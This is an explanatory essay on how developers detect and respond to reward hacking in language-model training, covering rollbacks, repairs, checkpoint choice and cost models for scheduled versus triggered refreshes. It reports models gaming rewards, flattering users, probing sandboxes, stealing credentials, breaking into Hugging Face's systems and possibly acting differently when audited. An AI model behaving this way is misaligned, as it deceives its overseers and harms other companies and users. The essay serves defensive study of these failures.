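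A hack may also change behavior not directly related to it. When Prime Intellect rewarded stories about an ancient forest for containing the word "Tuesday", the model began writing a different sort of story. The frequencies of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, with "iron" rising by 20. A developer tracking ordinary vocabulary would have noticed a change without knowing about the hidden reward. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shift, because copper keys and copper-colored leaves fit in a forest story.

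## After an alarm: pausing, rolling back and repairing

When an alarm sounds, developers can repair the reward source while training continues, pause training until the repair is ready, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint and train again with the repaired source. These options differ in how much longer the policy earns reward for hacking and how much it retains of what it learned from hacking.

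Continuing to train is risky when hacking spreads fast. In the simple growth model, the cumulative-sum alarm sounded when the hack rate was about 6%. If training continues during the repair, the rate reaches 31% after another 20 steps and 77% after 40. Deng and colleagues note that review and repair can remain a bottleneck even after developers detect hacks. At the speed of Wang and colleagues' slow format run, 40 more steps would raise the rate only from about 6% to about 7%, so a pause would gain little.

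If the flaw affects a known group of environments, developers can withdraw those and keep training on the rest instead of pausing the whole run. They can't do this if the flaw is in a reward model that scores every answer.

A pause stops the damage from growing but doesn't undo it. If hacking began abruptly, the policy may already have learned to look for flaws in the reward source by the time of the alarm, and fixing one flaw may lead it to exploit another.

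### Changing the reward under a policy that already hacks

Beigi and colleagues, who got early warning of hacking by questioning the policy, also tested what happens when the reward changes partway through training. They copied their coding model at about step 180, when 40% of its rollouts were hacks, and trained each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the copies that the reward had changed.

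| Reward after step 180 | Result |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests with two of the three known holes closed | After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of rollouts exploited the hole that was still open |
| Complete tests (the gold reward) | The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, and later to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, against 164 the first time |
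| Random numbers | Hack-like answers stayed at 4% to 7% |

Closing two of the three holes left the final hack rate almost as high as in the original run, which had no repair and levelled off near 65%. Between 85% and 91% of the hacks used the remaining hole. The model became better at explaining that hole 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit it more, so a developer could question the model after a repair to see where hacking might move next.

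The gold reward worked much better but did not eliminate the hack. For 20 steps the log-odds of hacking fell by about 0.12 per step, roughly as fast as they rise in the illustrations above. Then the decline nearly stopped, and the next 60 steps only lowered the hack rate from 6% to 3%. This makes sense because training can discourage a behavior only when it appears in rollouts, so the pressure weakens as the hack becomes rare.

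Comparing 22 steps with 164 exaggerates how much faster hacking returned. The 164 steps started from a model that had not yet discovered the exploits, while the 22 started from one that still hacked 3% of the time. When hacking first emerged, the average hack rate rose from 25% to 40% in about 16 steps. At that growth rate, going from 3% to 25% would take about 55 steps, so hacking returned perhaps two and a half times as fast, rather than seven and a half. Averaging over runs may explain part of the remaining difference. But the leftover 3% is a drawback of repairing the model in place, and a developer whose repair failed would have had only those 22 steps to notice.

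The model could also still explain the exploits. The combined score, which measures how often the model can explain a hacked solution, was 0.71 at the end of the gold-reward run and 0.73 when all three holes were closed. Only the random reward lowered the score, from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, but it is no use as a repair because a random reward can't teach a model to program.

### The case for rolling back

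Beigi and colleagues did not test a rollback, so their results support one only indirectly. In their original run, the model's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then collapsed to 12%. The model's ability to explain exploits passed its threshold at step 103. Rolling back from step 180 to step 100 would have meant repeating 80 steps of training, but would probably have lost little or no real programming ability. Training on the gold reward without rolling back also brought honest solutions back toward 49%, but some hacking remained, as did the model's knowledge of how to do it.

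A rollback looks most valuable when the repair might be incomplete. If a hole stayed open and the rerun followed the original course, sustained hacking would begin about 64 steps after step 100. When two of three holes were closed under a policy that already hacked, there was no clean period. The developer could use those 64 steps to catch the remaining hole, but would still need to close it, because a rollback with no repair mostly replays the same stretch of training.

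Evidence from reward models supports the same conclusion. Wolf and colleagues got better policies by restarting training from the original model after each refresh than by continuing from the latest policy.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes closest to testing a restart with programmatic verifiers. The researchers built a detector from the outputs of three runs that had learned to hack. They repeated those runs from the beginning, penalizing whatever the detector flagged, and hacking did not take over in any of them. The detector also suppressed hacking in seven runs with the training data in a different order, though in those runs the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the detector's scores. These results are encouraging for developers who want to use a failed run to protect its replacement, but the experiments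 tested a penalty rather than a repaired verifier, and every run started from step 0.

The main argument against rolling back is that it discards useful learning along with the hack. A policy trained on thousands of environments may have improved on nearly all of them while hacking a few. Repairing the policy without rolling back can also work when developers can identify hacks reliably. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that had learned to cheat during fine-tuning recovered when reinforcement learning penalized detected hacks, and its true reward kept improving. The penalty required knowing during training which rollouts were hacks, which is easy in an arithmetic puzzle and much harder in most production environments.

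### Choosing a checkpoint

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, recommends returning to the last "clean" checkpoint, doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. This is advice, not a tested result. The difficult part is deciding which checkpoint is clean.

In the growth model, a hack that makes up 6% of rollouts at the alarm made up 0.8% 20 steps earlier, 0.1% 40 steps earlier and 0.02% 60 steps earlier. To be fairly confident that a checkpoint hacks less than 0.1% of the time, a developer has to sample about 3,000 rollouts and find no hacks. Twelve training steps produce about that many rollouts at 256 per step. The developer can sample more efficiently by concentrating on the tasks where the hack later appeared. Questions like those of Beigi and colleagues could also help identify a checkpoint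 at which the policy doesn't yet understand the exploit.

Sometimes no checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run is clean. The *Countdown-Code* models learned to cheat during the earlier fine-tuning, so rolling back to the first step of reinforcement learning would not have removed the habit. The repair had to be made in the fine-tuning data. With the cheating solutions removed, the true reward rose to about 0.78.

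OpenAI had a similar problem when its models began mentioning goblins too often. It had rewarded the "Nerdy" personality only when a prompt asked for it, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it believes that model-written answers carried the habit from one stage of training to the next. The company removed the faulty reward and filtered its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed the same habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt to suppress it. An instruction may be good enough for a verbal tic, but it would be a poor remedy for cheating, because the model would still have the habit wherever the instruction was missing.

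### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic gave the fullest public account of these decisions in production when it described its efforts to prevent cheating during training. The company had noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack only late in that model's training. It then began building monitoring tools, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

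Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to "the reviewer" led to a three-day rollback in February 2026. The habit had come from other environments, whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this habit or the excessive disclaimers, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

This is a triggered refresh with a rollback, and it avoided the main risk in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, which is repairing the reward source while continuing to train a policy that has already learned the hack. The notes to the reviewer also show why patching a single environment may not be enough, since the behavior had spread to tasks whose own reward may have been sound. Anthropic doesn't give hack rates for the resumed run, so outsiders can't tell how well the rollback worked or whether a repair without one would have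 done as well.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could vet and fix them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real thinking. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations and, in the process, found other problems in code that had grown messy.

Anthropic used the month-long freeze that began in April to overhaul the whole system. One group rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to meet an agreed specification, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every fixed environment to pass certification again before it could enter another training run.

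Staff flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze, which is a lot for a company that already had an automated review. Some were probably already in the backlog of flags, so the figure doesn't measure how many the monitors had missed, but it suggests that alarms alone had not kept the environments in good order. In effect, Anthropic used triggers for urgent problems and the freeze for flaws that had accumulated. The freeze was a planned overhaul of every environment, including those that had set off no alarm. It wasn't strictly a scheduled refresh, because the growing backlog prompted it and Anthropic did not commit to repeating it at fixed intervals.

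After the overhaul, reviewers still wrongly dismissed some correct flags, and some flaws escaped detection altogether. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and working with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Both changes are needed, because stricter criteria would add to the reviewers' workload if the monitors kept raising as many false alarms. In a later assessment of four security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove flawed environments.

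#### What flawed environments can teach

To find out what might have happened without this work, Anthropic took 80 real environments it knew were hackable and trained a large model on them. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, report that the model learned to hack and then behaved much worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

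The experiment had a far higher concentration of flawed environments than an ordinary training run, so it shows what hacking can lead to, not what Anthropic's repairs prevented. The model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a chance to earn reward by misbehaving. After an alarm, a developer who repairs the source in place and then runs ordinary behavior tests could therefore easily conclude that the policy is fine. The tests need to include tasks where cheating would earn reward.

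### When the alarm comes after training

A run can be rolled back during training only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which nobody did. In a training run that contributed to an internal research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI measured the rise only after the run, while investigating how the finished model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

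By then, OpenAI could no longer save the model by rolling it back three days, and it quarantined the trained model's weights. It has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts about dangerous behavior, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the training speed of Meta's largest *Llama 2* model, 30 minutes is only five or six steps. A similar rule for reward hacking would make pausing the default when a reviewer is unsure, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive.

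Developers can also roll back a model that is already in use, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update released in April 2025. OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

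Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Two days after the release was complete, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because a complete earlier model was available. But it didn't repair the reward signals, so a new model trained on the same mixture could have developed the same fault. Collecting more ratings from the same users would not have helped, since those users had liked the flattering version.

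### Making a repair last

A hack may survive a repair that only changes how much each part of a reward counts. In his book *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a search agent that could earn points for tidy searching while giving wrong answers. He argues that adjusting the weights would only have moved the hack to another part of the reward. His solution was to reward good searching only when the answer is correct.

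This removes that particular incentive, but a policy that rarely answers correctly will now earn almost nothing from honest work, and hacking tends to start sooner when honest reward is scarce. All of the reward also now depends on the correctness check, so any flaw in it becomes more valuable to exploit.

If the underlying reward still favors cheating, patching exploits one at a time mainly changes which form the cheating takes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in simulated settings with written rules, such as financial regulations. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a patch to the rules and gave no reward to later strategies that violated it. The process never stabilized, because each patch redirected the model toward subtler loopholes. The setup probably overstates the difficulty,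 since the model could read all the patches and earned extra reward for beating the best score so far. Even so, the outcome resembles the result of closing two holes out of three.

For its MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi combines repair in place with a correction to the reward. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), staff regularly audit rollouts during training and use what they find to clean up environments and restrict access. An AI grader also sets the reward of every confirmed hack to zero before the training method compares the attempts in a group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are honest passes, 4 are hacks and 8 fail. The correction raises the advantage of the honest passes from 1 to about 1.7 and lowers that of the hacks from 1 to about −0.6, the same as the failures.

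Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both models' training, which is a good result for a large production run. But the figure includes only hacks that the grader recognized, and training on the grader's verdicts may teach the policy to evade it. An independent audit that doesn't affect the reward would help check for hacks the grader missed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theoretical test for when a repair is finished. Its method alternates between correcting a reward function from preferences and finding the best policy for the corrected version. The paper proves that once the best policy stops changing, it performs at least as well as a reference policy, under assumptions that include the repaired reward agreeing with every preference collected. Developers of language models can't find the best policy exactly, and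 matching a reference policy is a modest goal. But the proof supports training on the repaired source for a while, looking for new hacks and repairing it again before trusting it.

A few steps without detected hacking after a repair are weak evidence that it worked. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, hacking receded after about ten steps, then returned around step 25 in a form that succeeded. If a missed variant makes up 0.1% of rollouts and its log-odds grow by 0.1 per step, it will reach the 6% level that triggered the earlier alarm after about 41 steps. Developers should keep auditing closely for at least that long after training resumes, and for much longer if the original hack spread slowly.

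## Comparing the costs of schedules and triggers

Researchers don't seem to have compared scheduled and triggered refresh on the same training runs, so a comparison has to start from a mathematical model. The one below uses invented numbers and is mainly useful for identifying which quantities determine the better choice. The most important is the share of hacks that the trigger misses.

### A simple cost model

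Suppose each training step after hacking begins (a "hacked step") costs 1, and a refresh costs $c$ on the same scale. Hacking begins at any given step with probability $\lambda$.

With a refresh every $T$ steps, the refreshes cost $c/T$ per step. Hacking is equally likely to begin at any point between two refreshes, so it lasts $T/2$ steps on average before the next one removes it. The total cost per step is

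$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at $T=\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$. With $c=50$ and $\lambda=1/1000$, that is $\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx316$ steps. The refresh and hacking terms are then 0.158 each, for a total of 0.32.

For a trigger, suppose auditing rollouts costs 0.05 per step, false alarms cause one needless refresh every 2,000 steps, and a real alarm comes 20 steps after hacking starts. This delay is close to that of the cumulative sum in the earlier illustration.

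| Cost of the trigger | Arithmetic | Per step |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | | 0.050 |
| False alarms | 50/2,000 | 0.025 |
| Refreshes after real alarms | 50/1,000 | 0.050 |
| Hacked steps before the alarm | 20/1,000 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 0.145 |

The trigger costs less than half as much as the schedule. It uses 1.5 refreshes per 1,000 steps instead of 3.2, and each hack lasts 20 steps instead of 158.

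Auditing less often can lower the total cost further. If auditing every ten steps cuts the audit cost to 0.005 and lengthens the delay to about 30 steps, the total falls to 0.11.

### Missed hacks and a backstop

So far the trigger has caught every hack. Suppose instead that it misses a share $m$ of them, and that each missed hack lasts 1,000 steps, until the run ends or somebody notices by chance. A missed hack costs 1,000, while a caught one costs 70 (50 for the refresh and 20 for the delay). The cost per step becomes

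$$0.075+\frac{70(1-m)+1000m}{1000}=0.145+0.93m.$$

This passes the schedule's 0.316 when $m$ reaches about 18%. At $m=0.3$ the trigger costs 0.42.

A developer can also combine the two, using the trigger for the hacks it catches and a scheduled refresh as a backstop for the rest. The backstop only has to deal with missed hacks, which begin at a rate of $\lambda m$, so its best interval is longer: $\sqrt{2c/(\lambda m)}$, or 577 steps at $m=0.3$. The costs per step are then:

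- 0.075 for audits and false alarms
- 0.049 for the hacks that the trigger catches
- 0.087 for backstop refreshes
- 0.087 for missed hacks, which now last 289 steps on average

The total is 0.30, less than either method alone, though only slightly less than the schedule.

With these numbers, the trigger alone is cheapest if it misses fewer than 10% of hacks. Between 10% and about 40%, the combination is cheapest. Above that, the audits cost more than they save, so the schedule alone is cheapest.

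Developers will find it hard to tell where a real monitor falls in this range, because its catch rate on known hacks is weak evidence of how well it catches hacks nobody has thought of. They can get a rough lower bound on $m$ by counting the hacks that the monitor missed but people found by other means.

### Changing the assumptions

The table compares five versions of the model. The trigger's cost assumes it misses nothing, and the last column gives the miss rate at which the trigger and the schedule cost the same.

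| Version | Best interval | Schedule | Trigger | Break-even misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 316 | 0.32 | 0.145 | 18% |
| Harm grows after onset | 247 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Each repair works half the time | 183 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Each repair also discards 60 earlier steps | 316 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 20% |
| Hacking begins 2.5 times as often | 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 11% |

#### Growing harm

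If harm per step grows at a steady rate $g$ after onset, a hack that lasts $u$ steps causes $gu^2/2$ of harm. The average over all possible starting points is $gT^2/6$ per onset, compared with $T/2$ in the basic model. Halving the interval cuts this harm to a quarter instead of a half, so short schedules do better. The best interval becomes $(3c/\lambda g)^{1/3}$. The table uses $g=0.01$, so a hacked step is as harmful as in the basic model 100 steps after onset and more harmful after that.

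If harm grows as a hack continues, a quick alarm is also more valuable, because the first 20 steps do very little damage. But a hack that lasts 1,000 steps now does 5,000 units of harm, so a trigger that misses even 4% of hacks loses its advantage over a schedule.

Once the hack rate reaches 100%, harm could still grow if hacking changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues asked checkpoints from their coding runs questions unrelated to coding. Misaligned answers became more common as the models got better at explaining exploits, and a linear fit across the checkpoints accounted for 77% of the variation. Both quantities rise during training, so this is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to consider that later hacked steps may do more damage than early ones.

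#### Repairs that fail

If a scheduled refresh removes the hack with probability $q$, the average hack lasts $T(1/q-1/2)$ steps. At $q=0.5$ that is $1.5T$, three times as long as when every refresh works. The schedule then has to run more often, and even so its cost is 0.55. Failed repairs affect the trigger less, provided that the alarm sounds again after each one, because another attempt follows within 20 steps, compared with 183 for the schedule.

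The table uses the same $q$ for both methods, which probably favors the schedule because a scheduled batch of labels may contain no example of the exploit.

#### Rollback

A rollback discards the hacked steps, which the comparison already includes, and some honest training steps from before onset. If it discards 60 honest steps, each real onset adds 60 steps to the total under either method, so the difference between the methods hardly changes.

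The choice between rollback and repair in place depends on how much sooner a model hacks again once it has hacked before. Hacking returned faster in such a model, perhaps two and a half times as fast, so the last row of the table raises $\lambda$ by that factor. Repair in place then costs 0.25 per step with a trigger, while a rollback that keeps $\lambda$ at its original value costs 0.21. With these figures, a rollback is worthwhile once repair in place would nearly double the rate of onset. The real factor is uncertain because the relapse was measured after the original flawed tests were put back.

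Rollback also requires an old enough checkpoint. Supercomputer operators have a similar problem with memory errors that silently corrupt a calculation. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) showed that the best interval between checkpoints is about $\sqrt{2C\mu}$, where $C$ is the time needed to save one and $\mu$ is the average time between errors. It also proved that the detection delay doesn't belong in this formula, where an earlier paper had included it, because every error incurs the delay whatever the interval.

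The longer the delay after onset, the more checkpoints a developer has to keep. If saving a checkpoint takes as long as half a training step and onsets come every 1,000 steps, the formula gives an interval of about 32 steps between checkpoints. To be sure of having one from at least 60 steps before onset, a developer has to keep the last four if an alarm goes off 20 steps after onset, or the last thirteen if they rely on refreshes every 316 steps.

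### Maintenance theory

Engineers worked out the scheduling half of this model decades ago for equipment whose failures only an inspection can reveal, such as a standby generator. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe the best-known version, by Richard Barlow, Frank Proschan and colleagues. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and each hour that a failure goes undetected adds a further cost. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* shows that when failures come at a constant rate, the best interval is approximately the square root given above. It adds that managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

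The chapter also gives an exact condition, which counts only one failure at a time. The simple model adds up the harm from overlapping hacks, so it slightly overstates the cost of waiting. Under the exact condition, the best schedule in the illustration refreshes every 355 steps and costs 0.30. Applying the same condition to the other methods raises the break-even share of misses from 18% to about 22%. It also lowers the cost of the combined policy at $m=0.3$ to about 0.29, which leaves it almost no advantage over the schedule.

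The best refresh frequency is proportional to the square root of the rate at which hacking begins, so even a large error in estimating that rate adds only a modest cost. A developer who thinks hacking begins a quarter as often as it really does will refresh half as often as they should, which raises the cost only 25% above the minimum. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal inspection times with three approximations and found that none cost more than 0.5% extra. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews inspection planning for structures such as bridges and offshore platforms, and reports that for a single component, a fixed interval or a fixed alarm threshold performs about as well as a computed optimum. Calculating a refresh interval to the nearest step therefore has little benefit.

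If the risk of failure changes over time, the frequency of inspection should be proportional to the square root of that risk. For example, if onset is forecast to be four times as likely late in training, refreshes should be twice as frequent then. When the risk is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

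Kaio and Osaki show that when inspections can miss a failure, the first should come after a longer wait and later ones at shorter, equal intervals. This is because a new machine certainly works, but one that has passed a fallible inspection may already have failed. The same reasoning applies to a training run that has passed a fallible audit.

Condition-based maintenance, in which engineers replace a part when measurements show enough wear, is relevant to the combined policy. Kálosi, Kapodistria and Resing (2016), in *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, study a part that technicians can replace at planned reviews or when some other part stops the machine. The best rule is to replace it once wear passes a limit that depends on the time until the next planned review.

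An alarm threshold could vary in the same way. Suppose a refresh costs as much as 50 hacked steps, and one will happen in 30 steps even if an extra one is done now. The extra refresh would prevent only 30 hacked steps, so waiting costs less even if the alarm is certainly right. This holds only if those 30 steps do no lasting harm. When hacking spreads quickly, pausing the run or bringing the planned refresh forward is safer.

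### Retraining models as data change

A closer parallel is deciding when to retrain a model whose data are changing, such as a fraud detector when customers' habits shift. Researchers have compared schedules and triggers directly for this problem, and their results conflict.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings. On synthetic data with an abrupt change halfway through, a fixed schedule reached 70% accuracy after the change, compared with 62% for a trigger based on the error rate and 61% for ADWIN, a standard statistical change detector. The schedule also did best when the change was gradual. The triggers did slightly better when the data switched back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

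The error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings on noise before the data changed, and when retraining was fast, it often had none left after the change. ADWIN had the opposite problem and was too insensitive to detect most gradual change. Slower retraining improved the error-rate trigger by 22 points because it couldn't fire again while a retraining was under way. A minimum gap between triggered refreshes might help for the same reason.

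Dasari also found that when retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped. Similarly, a team whose labels take ten days to collect can't run a weekly refresh, even if the formula recommends one.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used past data to choose the threshold or fixed interval that best balanced the cost of retraining against the cost of a stale model. The threshold did better in seven of nine tests. On electricity prices, it cost 8% more than the best possible sequence of decisions, compared with 64% more for the fixed interval and 286% more for ADWIN.

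The most likely explanation is that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tuned their threshold to the cost of retraining, whereas ADWIN reacts to any change it detects, however little retraining would help. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in ADWIN. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current and retrained models and retrains only if the expected gain justifies the cost. In one test where retraining was expensive, the best choice was never to retrain. Their method almost never did, but ADWIN retrained about once per run. *RCCDA* (2025) takes a related approach, using a threshold rule that provably keeps updates within a resource budget.

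Only Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, assign separate penalties to retraining, raising an alert and rolling back. Their policy retrains only if a detector fires, enough labels are available and performance has measurably dropped. It tries the new model on a small share of cases before adopting it. Contrary to their expectations, the policy did not do best everywhere in tests on 13 data streams. Retraining often did better when the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction. On four streams the cautious policy beat three simpler ones (retraining on a schedule, retraining at every detection and never retraining), but only within a range of penalties. On one of these streams, the range was about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining.

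At the lowest price, removing the trial stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many new models that would have helped. Checks on repairs to a reward source can also be too strict and reject useful repairs, though a bad repair probably does more damage than one bad classifier.

These studies support the model's main conclusion that the ranking of schedules and triggers depends on the cost of a refresh and the quality of the trigger. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) shows mathematically that the ranking also depends on how long conditions last before they change. But unlike with a reward source, the true answers for the fraud detector eventually become available on their own, so its owner can measure its errors without paying for gold labels.

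### When an optimizer produces the fault

Maintenance theory usually assumes that inspecting a machine doesn't change how it fails, and often that a repair makes it as good as new. Both assumptions may be wrong for reward hacking. Repairing a reward source changes what the policy learns next, and the policy may exploit another flaw or return to the old one faster than before.

Repairs also change the mix of faults, because they remove the hacks that the trigger can catch. Suppose a reward source has ten equally likely exploits and the trigger misses three of them, so $m$ is 0.3 at first. Once developers have permanently fixed the other seven, the trigger misses every remaining hack. Hacking now begins less often, at a rate of 0.0003 per step, but the trigger's audits and false alarms still cost 0.075.

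| Policy | Cost at first | Cost after the seven repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Schedule alone | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Trigger with a backstop | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The trigger would have stopped firing by this point, which would make its record look excellent. In a real run, the policy also becomes able to carry out new exploits, and the trigger may catch some of them. It is therefore better to keep the trigger but put more of the budget into a different kind of check.

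Some theory deals with faults that respond to inspection. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a limited number of visits, and an opponent can count them and choose when to break the rules, for example by diverting nuclear material. A predictable schedule is a mistake in this game because the opponent can safely break the rules between visits. The model mostly doesn't fit reward hacking today, because ordinary training rewards each rollout separately and so gives a policy no reason to wait until a refresh has passed. It would apply if a policy could recognize audits and behave differently during them. Choosing audited rollouts at random from ordinary training batches is a precaution that takes little effort.

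### Choosing a policy for each reward source

In this model, frequent, low-cost checks suit programmatic verifiers. Hidden tests might cost 0.01 per step instead of 0.05, which lowers the trigger's total cost to 0.105. The repair will probably cost more than the checks. In interviews by the research group Epoch AI, people who work on training environments said that preventing reward hacking takes extensive iteration on both environments and tasks. But if a language model can do the repairs automatically, $c$ may be very small. When $c$ is below about 3, a frequent schedule costs less than a trigger with audits at 0.05 per step, because the audits alone cost more than searching for flaws and patching them every 50 steps or so.

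The verifier's backstop, a fresh search for exploits, matters most when tasks or tools have changed, because new exploits are then most likely.

An AI judge suits the combined policy well. A stronger judge can audit a sample of answers every ten or twenty steps, but judges share many errors, so $m$ could easily be above 10%. The scheduled part should then use a different kind of check, such as people comparing early and late answers, rather than another AI judge with the same rubric.

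Audits are expensive for reward models trained on human ratings. If expert labels raise the cost of an audit to 0.5, a trigger that audits at every step costs 0.60, nearly twice as much as the schedule, even if it misses nothing. Auditing every ten steps lowers the cost to about 0.16, but only if the experts can see what the original raters missed. If they can't, a schedule is the better choice. But if the refresh uses the same raters and instructions, $q$ may be close to zero, and then no refresh interval will help.

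The gradual decline of reward models needs a different formula, since it has no sudden onset. Gao and colleagues extended their scaling law to a run divided into $k$ equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model. If the law's coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up, the final gold reward increases by

$$\beta d\ln k,$$

where $d$ is the total distance from the starting model and $\beta$ is the coefficient that makes the gold reward turn down. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. Near $k$ stages, one more adds about $\beta d/k$, so if $c$ is the cost of a refresh in units of gold reward, the best number of stages is roughly $\beta d/c$. Halving the cost of labels would justify twice as many refreshes, whereas in the sudden-onset model it would justify only about 40% more. Gao and colleagues expect the law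 to break down when the stages become very short.
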